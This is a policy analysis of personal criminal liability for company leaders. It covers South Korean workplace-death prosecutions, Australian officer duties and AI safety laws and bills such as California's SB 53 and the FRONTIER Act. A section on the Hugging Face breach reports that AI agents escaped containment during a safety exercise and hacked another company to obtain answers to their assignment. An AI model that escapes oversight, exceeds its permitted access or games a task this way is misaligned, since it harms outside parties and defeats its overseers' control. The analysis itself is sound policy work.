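Park Soon-kwan, the chief executive, argued that he held the title in name only and that his son ran the company. The courts held that Park was the responsible managing officer. He had not checked the factory for hazards or prepared a manual for serious accidents, and the company's rules for assessing risk did not deal adequately with the danger of lithium explosions. KBS World's *Aricell Chief Sentenced to 15 Years for Hwaseong Factory Fire* (2025) reports that the Suwon District Court sentenced both father and son to 15 years in prison in September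 2025, the heaviest penalty since the Act took effect. Park's sentence also covered breaches of other labour laws, and his son was convicted under those laws and of negligence.

On 22 April 2026 the Suwon High Court cut the father's term to four years and the son's to seven. It did not find enough evidence that Park had handed much of the business to his son to evade responsibility, and it gave weight to the company's settlements with the bereaved families. It also acquitted the son of failing to provide emergency exits, because the safety regulations required an exit in each building that handled dangerous materials but did not mention each floor, so one on the first floor was enough. The Supreme Court upheld both terms and an 800 million won fine against Aricell on 20 October 2026.

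The commentary in 오마이뉴스 objects that on this reading a five-storey factory would need only one emergency exit, at ground level. It also argues that the settlements deserved much less weight. The company had approached families one by one instead of negotiating with their representatives, had calculated lost earnings from Chinese wages, and had made payment conditional on a letter asking the court not to punish it. The trial court had given the settlements only limited weight, warning that other companies would learn to pay after an accident instead of preventing one. On appeal, the settlements helped to shorten the chief executive's prison term.

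### The chairman who was not the chief executive

Two days after the Act took effect, a bank of stone powder collapsed at a Sampyo quarry and buried three workers. Prosecutors charged Chung Do-won, the chairman of the Sampyo group, as the responsible managing officer. They showed that staff reported to him, took his instructions and called him "TM", for top management.

A court in Uijeongbu acquitted Sampyo's chairman on 10 February 2026. According to 허, in *중처법 1호 사건 삼표 회장 무죄…‘경영책임자’ 해석이 쟁점*, the judge held that the responsible officer is normally the representative director, the person with legal power to act for the company. To convict anyone else, prosecutors must show that that person really represented and ran the business, and that as a result the representative director could not, or could barely, perform the duties in the Act. Legislators had considered including people who merely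 had substantial influence over a company, but dropped the idea.

The court also acquitted the representative director, whom prosecutors had charged only under the older safety law, because the evidence did not show that he had ordered or known of the unsafe work. Four people at the quarry received suspended sentences. The court acquitted the company under the new Act, so the first fatal accident the Act covered led to no convictions under it.

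The formal title mattered a great deal in both cases. Park held it and could not escape liability by saying that someone else was in charge. Chung went free because he did not hold it, although, according to 오마이뉴스, the court accepted that he had decided to increase production. The Chung ruling gives owners a reason to leave the title to someone else. Companies have not, however, been able to pass the liability to their safety chief. *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026) examined 53 lower-court rulings up to July 2025 and found none that treated a chief safety officer, independently, as the responsible managing officer.

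### How courts have used the Act

*중대재해로 사람 죽어도 10명 중 9명 ‘집행유예’* (장, 2026) reports that courts gave first judgments on 228 defendants, including companies, between the Act's start and June 2026. A member of the National Assembly obtained the figures for the article.

| Outcome at first trial | Defendants |
|---|---|
| Prison term to be served | 9 |
| Suspended prison term | 98 |
| Fine | 75 |
| Acquittal | 16 |
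| Other or not specified | 30 |

Final judgments were even more lenient. Of the 85 managers whose cases had ended by June 2026, three had to serve prison terms and 77 received suspended terms. One of the three was the former head of the shipbuilding firm Samkang S&C, who received a two-year sentence after deaths in March 2021, April 2021 and February 2022. The company paid the record fine of 2 billion won, as 아시아투데이's *중대재해 확정판결 22곳 공표…경영책임자 실형은 1명뿐* (2026) reports. The average company fine was 98 million won, about 2 percent of the maximum.

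Repeated deaths do not always lead to prison. On 24 November 2026 a court gave Kim Cheol-hee, the former chief executive of the steelmaker SeAH Besteel, a suspended two-year prison term. Five workers had died in accidents at its Gunsan factory since the Act took effect, according to 김 (2026), *10개월간 노동자 4명 숨진 세아베스틸 전 대표 ‘집유’…중대재해책임처벌 실효성 논란*.

Many cases never reach a judge, or reach one slowly. The National Assembly Research Service reviewed all 1,252 cases up to the middle of 2025 and found 917 still under investigation, according to *Director Lee* in The Asia Business Daily. Courts acquitted 10.7 percent of defendants, compared with 3.1 percent in criminal cases generally, and suspended 85.7 percent of sentences, compared with 36.5 percent. The gap in suspended sentences is weaker evidence of leniency than critics suggest, because ordinary criminal defendants include many repeat offenders,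 and a first-time offender who has compensated the family would often get a suspended sentence under any law. The high acquittal rate suggests that prosecutors find it hard to link a failure in the management system to a particular death.

In September 2026 the sentencing commission of South Korea's Supreme Court considered draft guidelines that set a normal range of 18 months to four years in prison for a fatal accident, and a maximum of 15 years in aggravated cases. The guidelines would raise the usual sentence, but a settlement with the victim's family would remain a strong ground for suspending it.

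In the 44 cases that had become final by the end of 2025, the most common breach by chief executives was failing to check whether the company identified and corrected hazards (41 times), followed by failing to make sure that safety managers could do their jobs (37 times). Both are failures of attention, which would be hard to prosecute under a law that required the executive to have known of the danger.

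### Deaths before and after the law

South Korea publishes two main counts of fatal accidents at work. One covers the deaths for which the state approved survivors' benefits that year. The other, which began in 2022, covers the deaths that inspectors investigate, except those where the employer clearly broke no law.

| Year | Deaths with benefits approved | Deaths investigated, January to September |
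|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 882 | No data |
| 2021 | 828 | No data |
| 2022 (Act takes effect) | 874 | 510 |
| 2023 | 812 | 459 |
| 2024 | 827 | 443 |
| 2025 | 872 | 457 |
| 2026 | Not yet available | 366 |

The first count barely fell, from an average of 855 a year in the two years before the Act to 846 in the four years from 2022. But it records deaths in the year the state approved the benefits, so the figure for 2022 includes accidents that happened before the Act. The second count has no figure from before the Act, and its steady fall between 2022 and 2024 may have continued an older trend.

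Deaths fell steeply in 2026, more than four years after the Act took effect. The labour ministry credits closer inspections and stronger efforts at workplaces, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026). About two-thirds of the drop was in construction, where deaths fell from roughly 210 to 150. A ministry official said earlier in the year that a recession had reduced the number of large building projects, so some of the improvement may reflect less building. Deaths in manufacturing rose 10.9 percent, partly because of a factory fire that killed 14 people in March.

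Firms with fewer than five employees might serve as a comparison group, because the Act does not apply to them. In 2025 deaths at these firms rose by 22, to 174, while deaths at workplaces with 50 or more employees rose by four, to 254, according to 경향신문's *산재 사망자 3년 만에 증가…‘산재와의 전쟁’ 첫 성적표 나왔다* (2026). We would expect this difference if the Act worked, but it covers a single year, and tiny firms differ from large ones in money, equipment and kind of work. The Research Service found no significant fall in deaths by August 2025 except at workplaces with 5 to 49 employees, most of which the Act had covered for less than two years.

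There is some evidence that companies responded to the Act before deaths changed. 이데일리's *CEO 처벌 커지자 달라진 기업…안전 예산, R&D보다 빨리 늘었다* (2026) reports that safety budgets have grown faster than research budgets as the legal risk to chief executives has risen. The extra money may go to machine guards or to paperwork for a future trial, and the totals do not separate the two. The figures also cannot show what effect the Act would have if courts enforced it more strictly, because chief executives can see from the news that most investigations take a long time and most sentences are suspended.

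### Australia's duty of due diligence

Australia's model work health and safety law, which every state except Victoria has adopted, takes a middle course. Section 27 requires each officer of a business to exercise due diligence to make sure the business meets its safety duties. Due diligence means taking reasonable steps to keep up to date on safety, understand the hazards of the company's operations, provide enough resources, make sure reports of danger reach someone who acts on them, and verify that all this happens in practice. An officer can breach the duty before anyone is hurt and even if no court convicts the company, so prosecutors don't have to prove a death or an agreement like the one in Blankenship's case. They must prove that the officer's steps fell short of what was reasonable, and there is no minimum prison term. An executive who receives a warning like Ross's would have to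 find out whether the mines had enough workers, and one who receives no warnings would have to check whether the reporting system works. The duty's effect on deaths is hard to isolate. Australia's rate fell from more than 28 deaths per million workers in 2007 to 13.8 in 2022, and Austin, in *Stiff penalties for workplace deaths are doing the job*, credits tougher penalties for much of the fall. But the rate had already reached 16.7 by 2013, when the model law was at most two years old.

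## What AI law and current bills say about individual leaders

South Korea and Australia give company leaders safety duties of their own, but the AI laws now in force place safety duties almost entirely on the company that builds the model. In California, an executive who hid a dangerous test result could expose the company to a fine, but the state's AI law sets no penalty for the executive. Several bills before the US Congress would go further, and one would imprison anyone who wilfully defied a government order to stop using a model.

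### What AI safety staff have reported

The best-documented accounts of pressure on AI safety staff concern OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed catastrophic-risk testing of its new model, GPT-4o, into one week, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine a model, down from months.

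Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit contracts threatened departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he had not known about the clause, and the company dropped it. Helen Toner, a former director, said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI replied that an outside review had found that product safety concerns did not drive the board's attempt to remove him.

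Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in protest and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026).

These accounts describe short deadlines, scarce resources and contracts that discouraged criticism, and some rely on anonymous staff. None describes a manager threatening a tester to get a result changed, which is the clearest case of interference under US aviation law. Under South Korea's law on fatal accidents, the scarce resources would count against a chief executive, but that law covers injuries to people, not the testing of AI models.

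### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to store and share code. More than a thousand agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company to find answers to their assignment, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei Could Face 20 Years In Jail* (2026). OpenAI did not know about the breach at the time. It later traced the breach mainly to a research model used only internally, and described the incident as the most severe activity of this kind it had found in its models, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026).

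Nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to break in, so it is hard to say who, if anyone, committed a crime. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown University law professor, told a Senate hearing in September that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws in such cases, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers instead.

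The breach helped drive the bills that followed. Legislators introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main House bill on AI safety, in the same month, and one of its sponsors, Erin Houchin, cited an AI system's escape from its developer's test environment that week. A draft had been public since June, so the bill was not purely a reaction to the breach. Two later proposals, from Senator Bernie Sanders and from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, responded to the hacking more directly.

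### California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the company.

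SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the authorities or to a superior. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. An officer who receives those reports would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about a problem, but the Act sets no penalty for ignoring the reports.

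An older Californian labour law forbids employers, and anyone acting for them, to retaliate against an employee who reports suspected lawbreaking. On its wording, an individual who violates it commits a misdemeanour and faces up to a year in jail and a fine of up to $1,000. A manager who sacked a researcher for telling the attorney general about a breach of SB 53 would be covered, although SB 53 itself provides no punishment for managers.

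Once New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, the attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Violations include making false statements. The Act has no whistleblower section, so safety staff must rely on the state's general protection for employees who report dangers to public safety.

Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, an outline by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. SB 315's duties also fall on the developer. Connecticut has passed a narrower law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

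### The EU AI Act and the UK Online Safety Act

The EU AI Act also fines companies. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules or for giving the regulator incorrect or misleading information. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, companies are expected to define who is responsible for severe risks at every level of the organisation, but the people given that responsibility face no fine under the code if things go wrong.

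Individual managers are more exposed when they retaliate against whistleblowers. The AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the directive requires member states to set penalties for any "natural or legal persons" who retaliate or try to stop a report. A manager in France or Germany who punished a tester for reporting a breach could therefore face a penalty under national law. The directive also protects contractors, whom SB 53's employee protections don't cover.

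The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 comes closer to the British banking regime. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can demand information from an online service and require the company to name a senior manager who can make sure it complies. If the company commits a crime by withholding the information or giving false answers, the named manager is guilty too, unless they took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. An officer who consented to the company's crime, or whose neglect led to it, can also be guilty of it.

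Suppose Ofcom asks a company for every test of how its service handles material that could harm children, and a team leaves out the worst result. Under the Online Safety Act, the named manager could be guilty without knowing about the omission, because failing to check would be enough. The Act covers some AI products, since it applies to search services and services that host users' content. But its purpose is to limit harmful and illegal content online, and it gives Ofcom no general power to ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

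| Law | Company's maximum penalty | Individual's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None in the Act; a misdemeanour for retaliation under older labour law |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the Act |
| EU AI Act | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | National penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers |
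| UK Online Safety Act | 10 percent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | Up to two years in prison |

### The FRONTIER Act: nobody at the company signs

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The bill's requirements increase with a developer's AI spending and revenue. All frontier developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has happened. Those that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years and have more than $50 million in revenue must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The biggest, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, must hire a licensed verification organisation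 to assess them continuously.

The penalties for breaking these rules apply only to companies. A developer owes up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, so one that reported an incident 30 days late could owe as much as $30 million.

The yearly audit must assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the safety framework. An auditor who found that the company had put nobody in charge, or someone with no authority, would have to report it, and the company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report. After a failure, the audit could help investigators find out who was responsible. But the bill places no duty or penalty on the person in charge, so it lacks the part of the British banking regime that makes a named manager take care.

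No executive at an AI developer has to sign the yearly audit or the developer's own reports, whereas the chief executive of a listed company must sign for its accounts. The lead auditor signs the audit, and a senior official at the verification organisation certifies that the organisation's assessments are accurate. When a large developer registers with the government, it must name three contacts, but the first is responsible only for receiving inquiries and doesn't need any authority over safety.

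The rule on false statements is also narrow. A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression in its report on a new model, and the largest developers may not misrepresent how they responded to a verifier's findings. A person who lied to the government in an incident report could still face prosecution under the general federal law on false statements, which carries up to five years in prison. That law requires a knowing and wilful falsehood, so it would be hard to use against an executive who made sure nobody wrote the report.

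The bill bars developers from holding a financial interest in their auditors or basing auditors' pay on their findings. Unlike the US rule on company accounts, it does not otherwise forbid executives to pressure auditors. It also does not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

### The clause that could imprison an executive

Section 8 would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, including its use inside the company. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of several kinds of incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it.

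An order binds the developer, its affiliates, their successors and "any other person" who knows about the order and acts together with them in the activity it restricts. Unlike the federal rules on court injunctions, the bill does not specifically mention a company's officers and employees, but an officer who knowingly kept a suspended model running would be taking part in the forbidden activity.

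The criminal clause covers anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully "directs, induces, or procures" a violation. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. In US federal law, "person" normally includes individuals, and "directs" describes the role a chief executive would play in a violation.

Suppose that on a Monday the Secretary orders a company to stop using a model, and its chief executive tells the engineers to keep it running until Friday because they need it to finish another product. The company could owe $50 million, at $10 million for each of the five days. The chief executive could go to prison, even if the model harmed nobody. He might also owe a civil penalty, because an individual who is bound by an order and breaks it is liable for the same $10 million a day as the company. The bill does not forbid the company from paying his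 fines.

This case would be easier to prove than most of the cases against executives in other industries. Prosecutors would have the order, evidence that the chief executive had received it, and the instruction to the engineers. He could not contest the civil penalty by arguing that a final order was mistaken, because the bill does not let a court re-examine the order's validity in an enforcement action.

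The clause has a large gap, because it applies only after the government has learned of the danger and issued an order. An executive who kept a frightening test result from the verifiers might prevent the order and avoid the risk of ten years in prison, though the company would owe a fine for denying the verifiers information. Executives therefore risk much harsher punishment under the bill for openly defying the government than for hiding things from it, although Gree's dehumidifiers and General Motors' ignition switch were both cases of concealment.

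### The missing whistleblower section

Safety staff are often the only people outside senior management who know about such a result. The Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act developed, protected employees who reported problems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill does not. It lets members of the public report critical incidents confidentially to the Department of Commerce. An employee could use this channel, but the bill does not stop the employer from dismissing someone who does.

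The bill would also override some state laws by barring states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* identifies the laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. Employment protection is not among the barred subjects, so the whistleblower part of SB 53 would probably survive. But it would protect employees less, because some of the duties whose breach they can now report would no longer apply.

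### The Hawley-Murphy bill and other proposals

Senators Hawley, a Republican, and Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news service, the bill would make a developer criminally and civilly liable for failing to build reasonable safeguards against hacking if the developer "knew, or had reason to know" what its agent could do. Anyone who knowingly operates an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking would also be liable.

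The test for developers is close to negligence, so it would address the problem Ohm described. Prosecutors would have to show only that the developer should have seen the danger and did too little, not that anyone wanted the agent to break in. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley had earlier described a narrower rule, under which prosecutors could charge companies that knew their agents were capable of crime.

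Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". As reported, its rules apply to developers and operators, and it is less clear how they would apply to a chief executive. A court might convict an executive who personally refused to pay for safeguards, because under US law anyone who causes a federal crime or helps commit it is guilty of that crime. An executive who left the safeguards to someone else would be harder to convict, unless courts extended the responsible corporate officer doctrine from food and drug law to AI.

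Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose the harshest penalties in their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. People who violated its prohibitions would face up to 20 years in prison, and organisations would face a "corporate death penalty", according to Sanders's office. The bill would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It defines superintelligence so broadly that developers could reasonably disagree about whether the best current models already qualify. This ambiguity matters more when a mistake could lead to prison rather than a fine.

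Politico published Anthropic's own draft bill in October 2026. According to The Next Web, the government could stop a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*, in Tom's Hardware, puts the threshold at 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a passage that overrode state laws. The disputed terms concern when the government can stop a model and don't address how the law should treat the executives who decided to run it.

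### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, and the chief executives of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that commits their companies to internal controls and to internal and external audits. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027.

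The leaders signed the accord in person, but they did not certify any facts by signing, and the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). A company that missed the December deadline would break its promise without breaking the law.

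### Plans for the new Congress

Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced, and Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would leave stricter state laws in place, expand incident reporting, and add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. Trahan published a summary on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so it is uncertain whether the new version will keep the criminal clause.

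Trump remains president and has resisted most proposals to regulate AI. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects pressure for rules on frontier models but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Democrats also gained governorships and state attorney general offices in November, so the next rules on executives may come from the states.

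### What existing law already covers

Executives of AI companies already face personal liability for what they tell investors. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are listed in the United States, so their chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their financial reports. When a company first registers shares for sale, its chief executive, finance chief and most of its directors sign the registration document. If the document contains a material falsehood or omits a required fact, buyers can sue the signatories without proving that the signatories knew. A signatory can avoid liability by showing that he or she made a reasonable investigation. The general ban on securities fraud also applies to private companies that sell shares to investors, but investors who sue under it must prove at least recklessness.

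These laws cover safety only where it matters to investors. If a company's registration document states that it tests every model for dangerous capabilities before release, but it skipped the tests on its most profitable model, the officers who signed could be liable to people who bought the shares. If the document doesn't mention testing, investors would find it much harder to sue. The Supreme Court held in 2024, in a case about the infrastructure company Macquarie, that pure silence does not violate the main rule against securities fraud, though investors can still sue over half-truths. People harmed by the model could not use these laws unless they had also bought shares. Dennis Muilenburg's penalty over the 737 MAX was likewise for misleading investors about the plane's safety.

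The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can also act against individuals. Ohm told the Senate hearing that this power could help to hold AI companies accountable. In 2023 the FTC imposed an order on James Cory Rellas, the chief executive of Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, after a data breach. The order requires him to set up a security programme at any future company he leads that collects data on more than 25,000 people. If an AI executive made false promises about safety, a similar order could continue to apply when they moved to another company, but it would not bar them from the industry.

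### The argument over AI executives

Giorgos Tsetis, who co-founded the supplement company Nutrafol and has invested in Anthropic and xAI, draws on his own experience to argue for personal liability in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change* (2026). He argues that a safety checklist covers only known tests, while personal liability makes a leader worry about what the list is missing and insist on hearing about problems early. He would punish leaders who released a system they knew was seriously dangerous, starved their safety teams of resources or ignored them, or hid problems from regulators. He would not punish every failure, and he leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal.

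His investments give him a reason to oppose costly rules, which makes his support for this one somewhat more credible. But he also says accountability built the consumer trust that made his own company succeed, so he may expect it to benefit AI companies too. His account of how liability changed his behaviour seems sincere, but it is one founder's recollection.

The economist Dean Baker thinks existing criminal law is enough if prosecutors are willing to use it. In *On the Money*, Baker (2026) compares AI executives to drunk drivers and argues that regulators appointed by Trump might be worse than none. In a longer version in Common Dreams, he relies on state prosecutors and gives the example of an AI system that hacks a city's traffic lights and causes fatal crashes. Baker is a political critic of the administration, and the article reads partly as an argument against giving it new powers.

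A prosecutor would probably have to prove that the executive was aware of a substantial risk and disregarded it. Baker's argument relies on industry leaders knowing better than anyone that AI is dangerous. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). A general warning is weak evidence of what an executive knew about a particular model. The Hugging Face breach is much better evidence, because OpenAI's managers now know that their agents can escape a test and attack another company. A second breach would put them in a position similar to supermarket president John Park's after his first warning about rats.

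Politicians on both sides have also called for punishment. Sanders (2026) wrote that anyone else who hacked websites and filed false visa applications would face arrest, and that prosecutors should treat AI chief executives the same way. The comparison leaves out intent, since a person who hacks a website has decided to do it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that the makers of an AI system that does illegal things should face "liability or criminal sanction". He represents many of the industry's employees, so he has more to lose than most politicians by saying so.

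Opponents have mostly attacked liability for AI companies in general, without addressing their leaders separately. *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), on the conservative site RedState, warns that the Hawley-Murphy proposal would chill development while the United States competes with China. It argues that only the person who commits a crime should answer for it, and compares the bill to holding carmakers liable when robbers escape in their cars. That objection is fair when a criminal uses an AI agent to steal, but it fits the Hugging Face breach badly because no criminal was directing the AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson also cited the race with China when he rejected calls for an emergency session. He leads the party whose president favours self-policing, and a slowdown in AI would hurt both politically.

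Fear of prison might make capable people refuse to run AI companies, or make executives so cautious that safer products reach the market late. The size of these effects depends on the mental state the law requires. The FRONTIER Act's criminal clause should worry few careful executives, since they can avoid it by obeying an order. The Hawley-Murphy test should worry them more, because a jury would decide after a breach which safeguards had been reasonable, in a field where even developers do not know how to prevent every escape.

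## What is known about whether personal liability changes conduct

The bills before Congress are based on the idea that managers take more care when they personally have something to lose. The best recent studies support this for pollution and workplace injuries, which fell by 8 to 23 percent after managers became more exposed to personal liability. Rare disasters are much harder to study. Prosecutors charge individuals in only about a third of the cases that companies settle.

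### When punishing the manager adds something

Polinsky and Shavell showed that a company may be unable to punish a careless employee enough to induce proper care, and they calculated how much it would need to be able to take. Suppose an accident would cause $1 million of harm, proper care takes $1,000 worth of effort from the employee, and a careful employee still has a 1 percent chance of an accident. If the job must be worth $50,000 to the employee, the company can induce proper care only if the employee has at least $939,000 in savings that it could seize. Few employees have that much. Raising the company's fine beyond the harm doesn't help, because a company that pays for all the harm is already doing what it can to make its staff careful.

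That conclusion assumes the company can pay. Suppose a chemical company has $100 million in assets and a tank that could cause $500 million of damage. The chance of a disaster is 2 percent without a new valve and 1 percent with it, and the valve costs $3 million. The valve is worth buying because it prevents $5 million of expected harm. But the company can lose at most $100 million, so the valve reduces its expected loss by only $1 million, and the company is better off not buying it.

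Now suppose the law also takes $5 million from a manager who left out the valve if the tank then fails. The manager's expected loss is $100,000, which may be more than any bonus for cutting costs. But the company gains $2 million by leaving out the valve, so it can raise the manager's salary by $100,000, or by several times that if the manager dislikes risk, and still come out ahead. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a company benefits from fines on its employees because their extra care saves it money. A company that cannot pay for the harm would instead want to offset the fines. It would be bankrupt after a disaster, so a promise to repay the manager's fine would be worth little, but it could pay a higher salary in advance.

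Hamdani and Klement argue that penalties on the company can also backfire, because the threat of destroying a whole professional firm, as happened to Arthur Andersen, may discourage its members from monitoring one another. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), by Jennifer Arlen and the law professor Reinier Kraakman, examines how to divide liability between a company and its staff. Kraakman had earlier developed the idea of gatekeepers, people who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an auditor who will not sign the accounts. Making gatekeepers liable is most useful where penalties do not deter the wrongdoers and the gatekeepers can detect the wrongdoing at reasonable cost.

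An aircraft inspector who can refuse a certificate is also a gatekeeper. But she works for the company she is checking, so threatening to fine her for signing would put her under pressure from both the law and her boss. Laws against interference instead penalize the boss for pressuring her.

### How often prosecutors charge individuals

The law professor Brandon Garrett has counted US cases in which companies avoided conviction through a deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreement. *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015) covers agreements up to 2014, and *Declining Corporate Prosecutions* (2020) extends the count to 2018. The US Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* covers companies and other organisations that courts convicted and sentenced.

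| US cases | Cases in which prosecutors also charged an individual |
|---|---|
| Agreements, 2001 to 2014 | 34 percent (104 of 306) |
| Agreements, 2001 to 2018 | 27 percent (134 of 497) |
| Agreements, 2017 and 2018 only | 32 percent (15 of 47) |
| Public companies that pleaded guilty or were convicted, 2001 to 2018 | 28 percent (48 of 169) |
| Organisations sentenced in the 2025 financial year | 62 percent of 110 |

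The drop to 27 percent is mainly due to a 2015 programme for Swiss banks, which produced many agreements but no charges against individuals. The rate in 2017 and 2018 was close to the earlier one, so the Yates memorandum of 2015, which told prosecutors to focus on individuals, had no visible effect. Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general, said in 2018 that prosecutors had not always enforced the memorandum strictly because doing so would have delayed settlements and wasted resources.

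Two-thirds of the sentenced organisations behind the 62 percent figure had fewer than 50 employees, and only 7 percent were publicly traded. In a small firm the owner often makes the decision that breaks the law, as at Gree USA.

Prosecutors charged 414 people in connection with the agreements up to 2014. At most 126 of them were vice-presidents or above, including 26 chief executives and 28 chief financial officers, and most of the others were middle managers. Courts convicted 308 people, and 128 of them went to prison, for an average of 40 months. About 15 percent of the cases failed before or at trial, a rate Garrett considers far higher than usual for white-collar crime.

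Antitrust cases are an exception. From 2016 to 2025 federal prosecutors charged 275 individuals and 91 companies with antitrust crimes, according to the US Department of Justice's *Corporations & Individuals Charged* (2025). Price-fixing usually requires specific people to make a deal with competitors, so investigators can identify who took part. Responsibility for an unreported defect, by contrast, may be spread across several departments, as it was at General Motors.

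Britain has had even less success in convicting individuals after companies settle. It introduced deferred prosecution agreements in 2014, and a decade later there had been 13 agreements and one conviction of an individual, according to Baksi (2024). The Law Gazette reports that related trials of individuals consistently end in acquittal or collapse. Prosecutors have since reached at least one more agreement, with Ultra Electronics over suspected bribery (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026).

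Most of these cases concern fraud, bribery or tax, so they are only a rough guide to safety cases. Still, they suggest that a manager at a large company has little reason to expect charges even if the company is caught. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) counted 74 US corporate settlements and guilty pleas in 2025, down from 104 in 2024 and 83 in 2023.

### Blaming subordinates

Prosecutors often depend on a company's own investigation to find out who did what. The senior managers who control the negotiations may escape while the company gives prosecutors their subordinates instead. *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) quotes Sally Yates's warning against accepting "the vice president in charge of going to jail".

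The figures on rank can't establish how often scapegoating happens, because junior staff do commit many of the acts. At the Upper Big Branch mine, for example, the superintendent had a methane monitor rewired. The risk is greatest where a junior employee carried out a senior person's unrecorded decision.

Judges have little power to reject deferred prosecution agreements. One federal judge refused to approve an agreement with the aerospace company Fokker Services, partly because prosecutors had charged no individuals and some of the employees involved still worked there. An appeals court overruled him in 2016. Garrett proposes that the law allow such agreements only if the company helps identify the culpable people. That would give prosecutors more evidence, but it would also give companies a stronger incentive to name someone, so prosecutors would need to check the company's account against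 its records.

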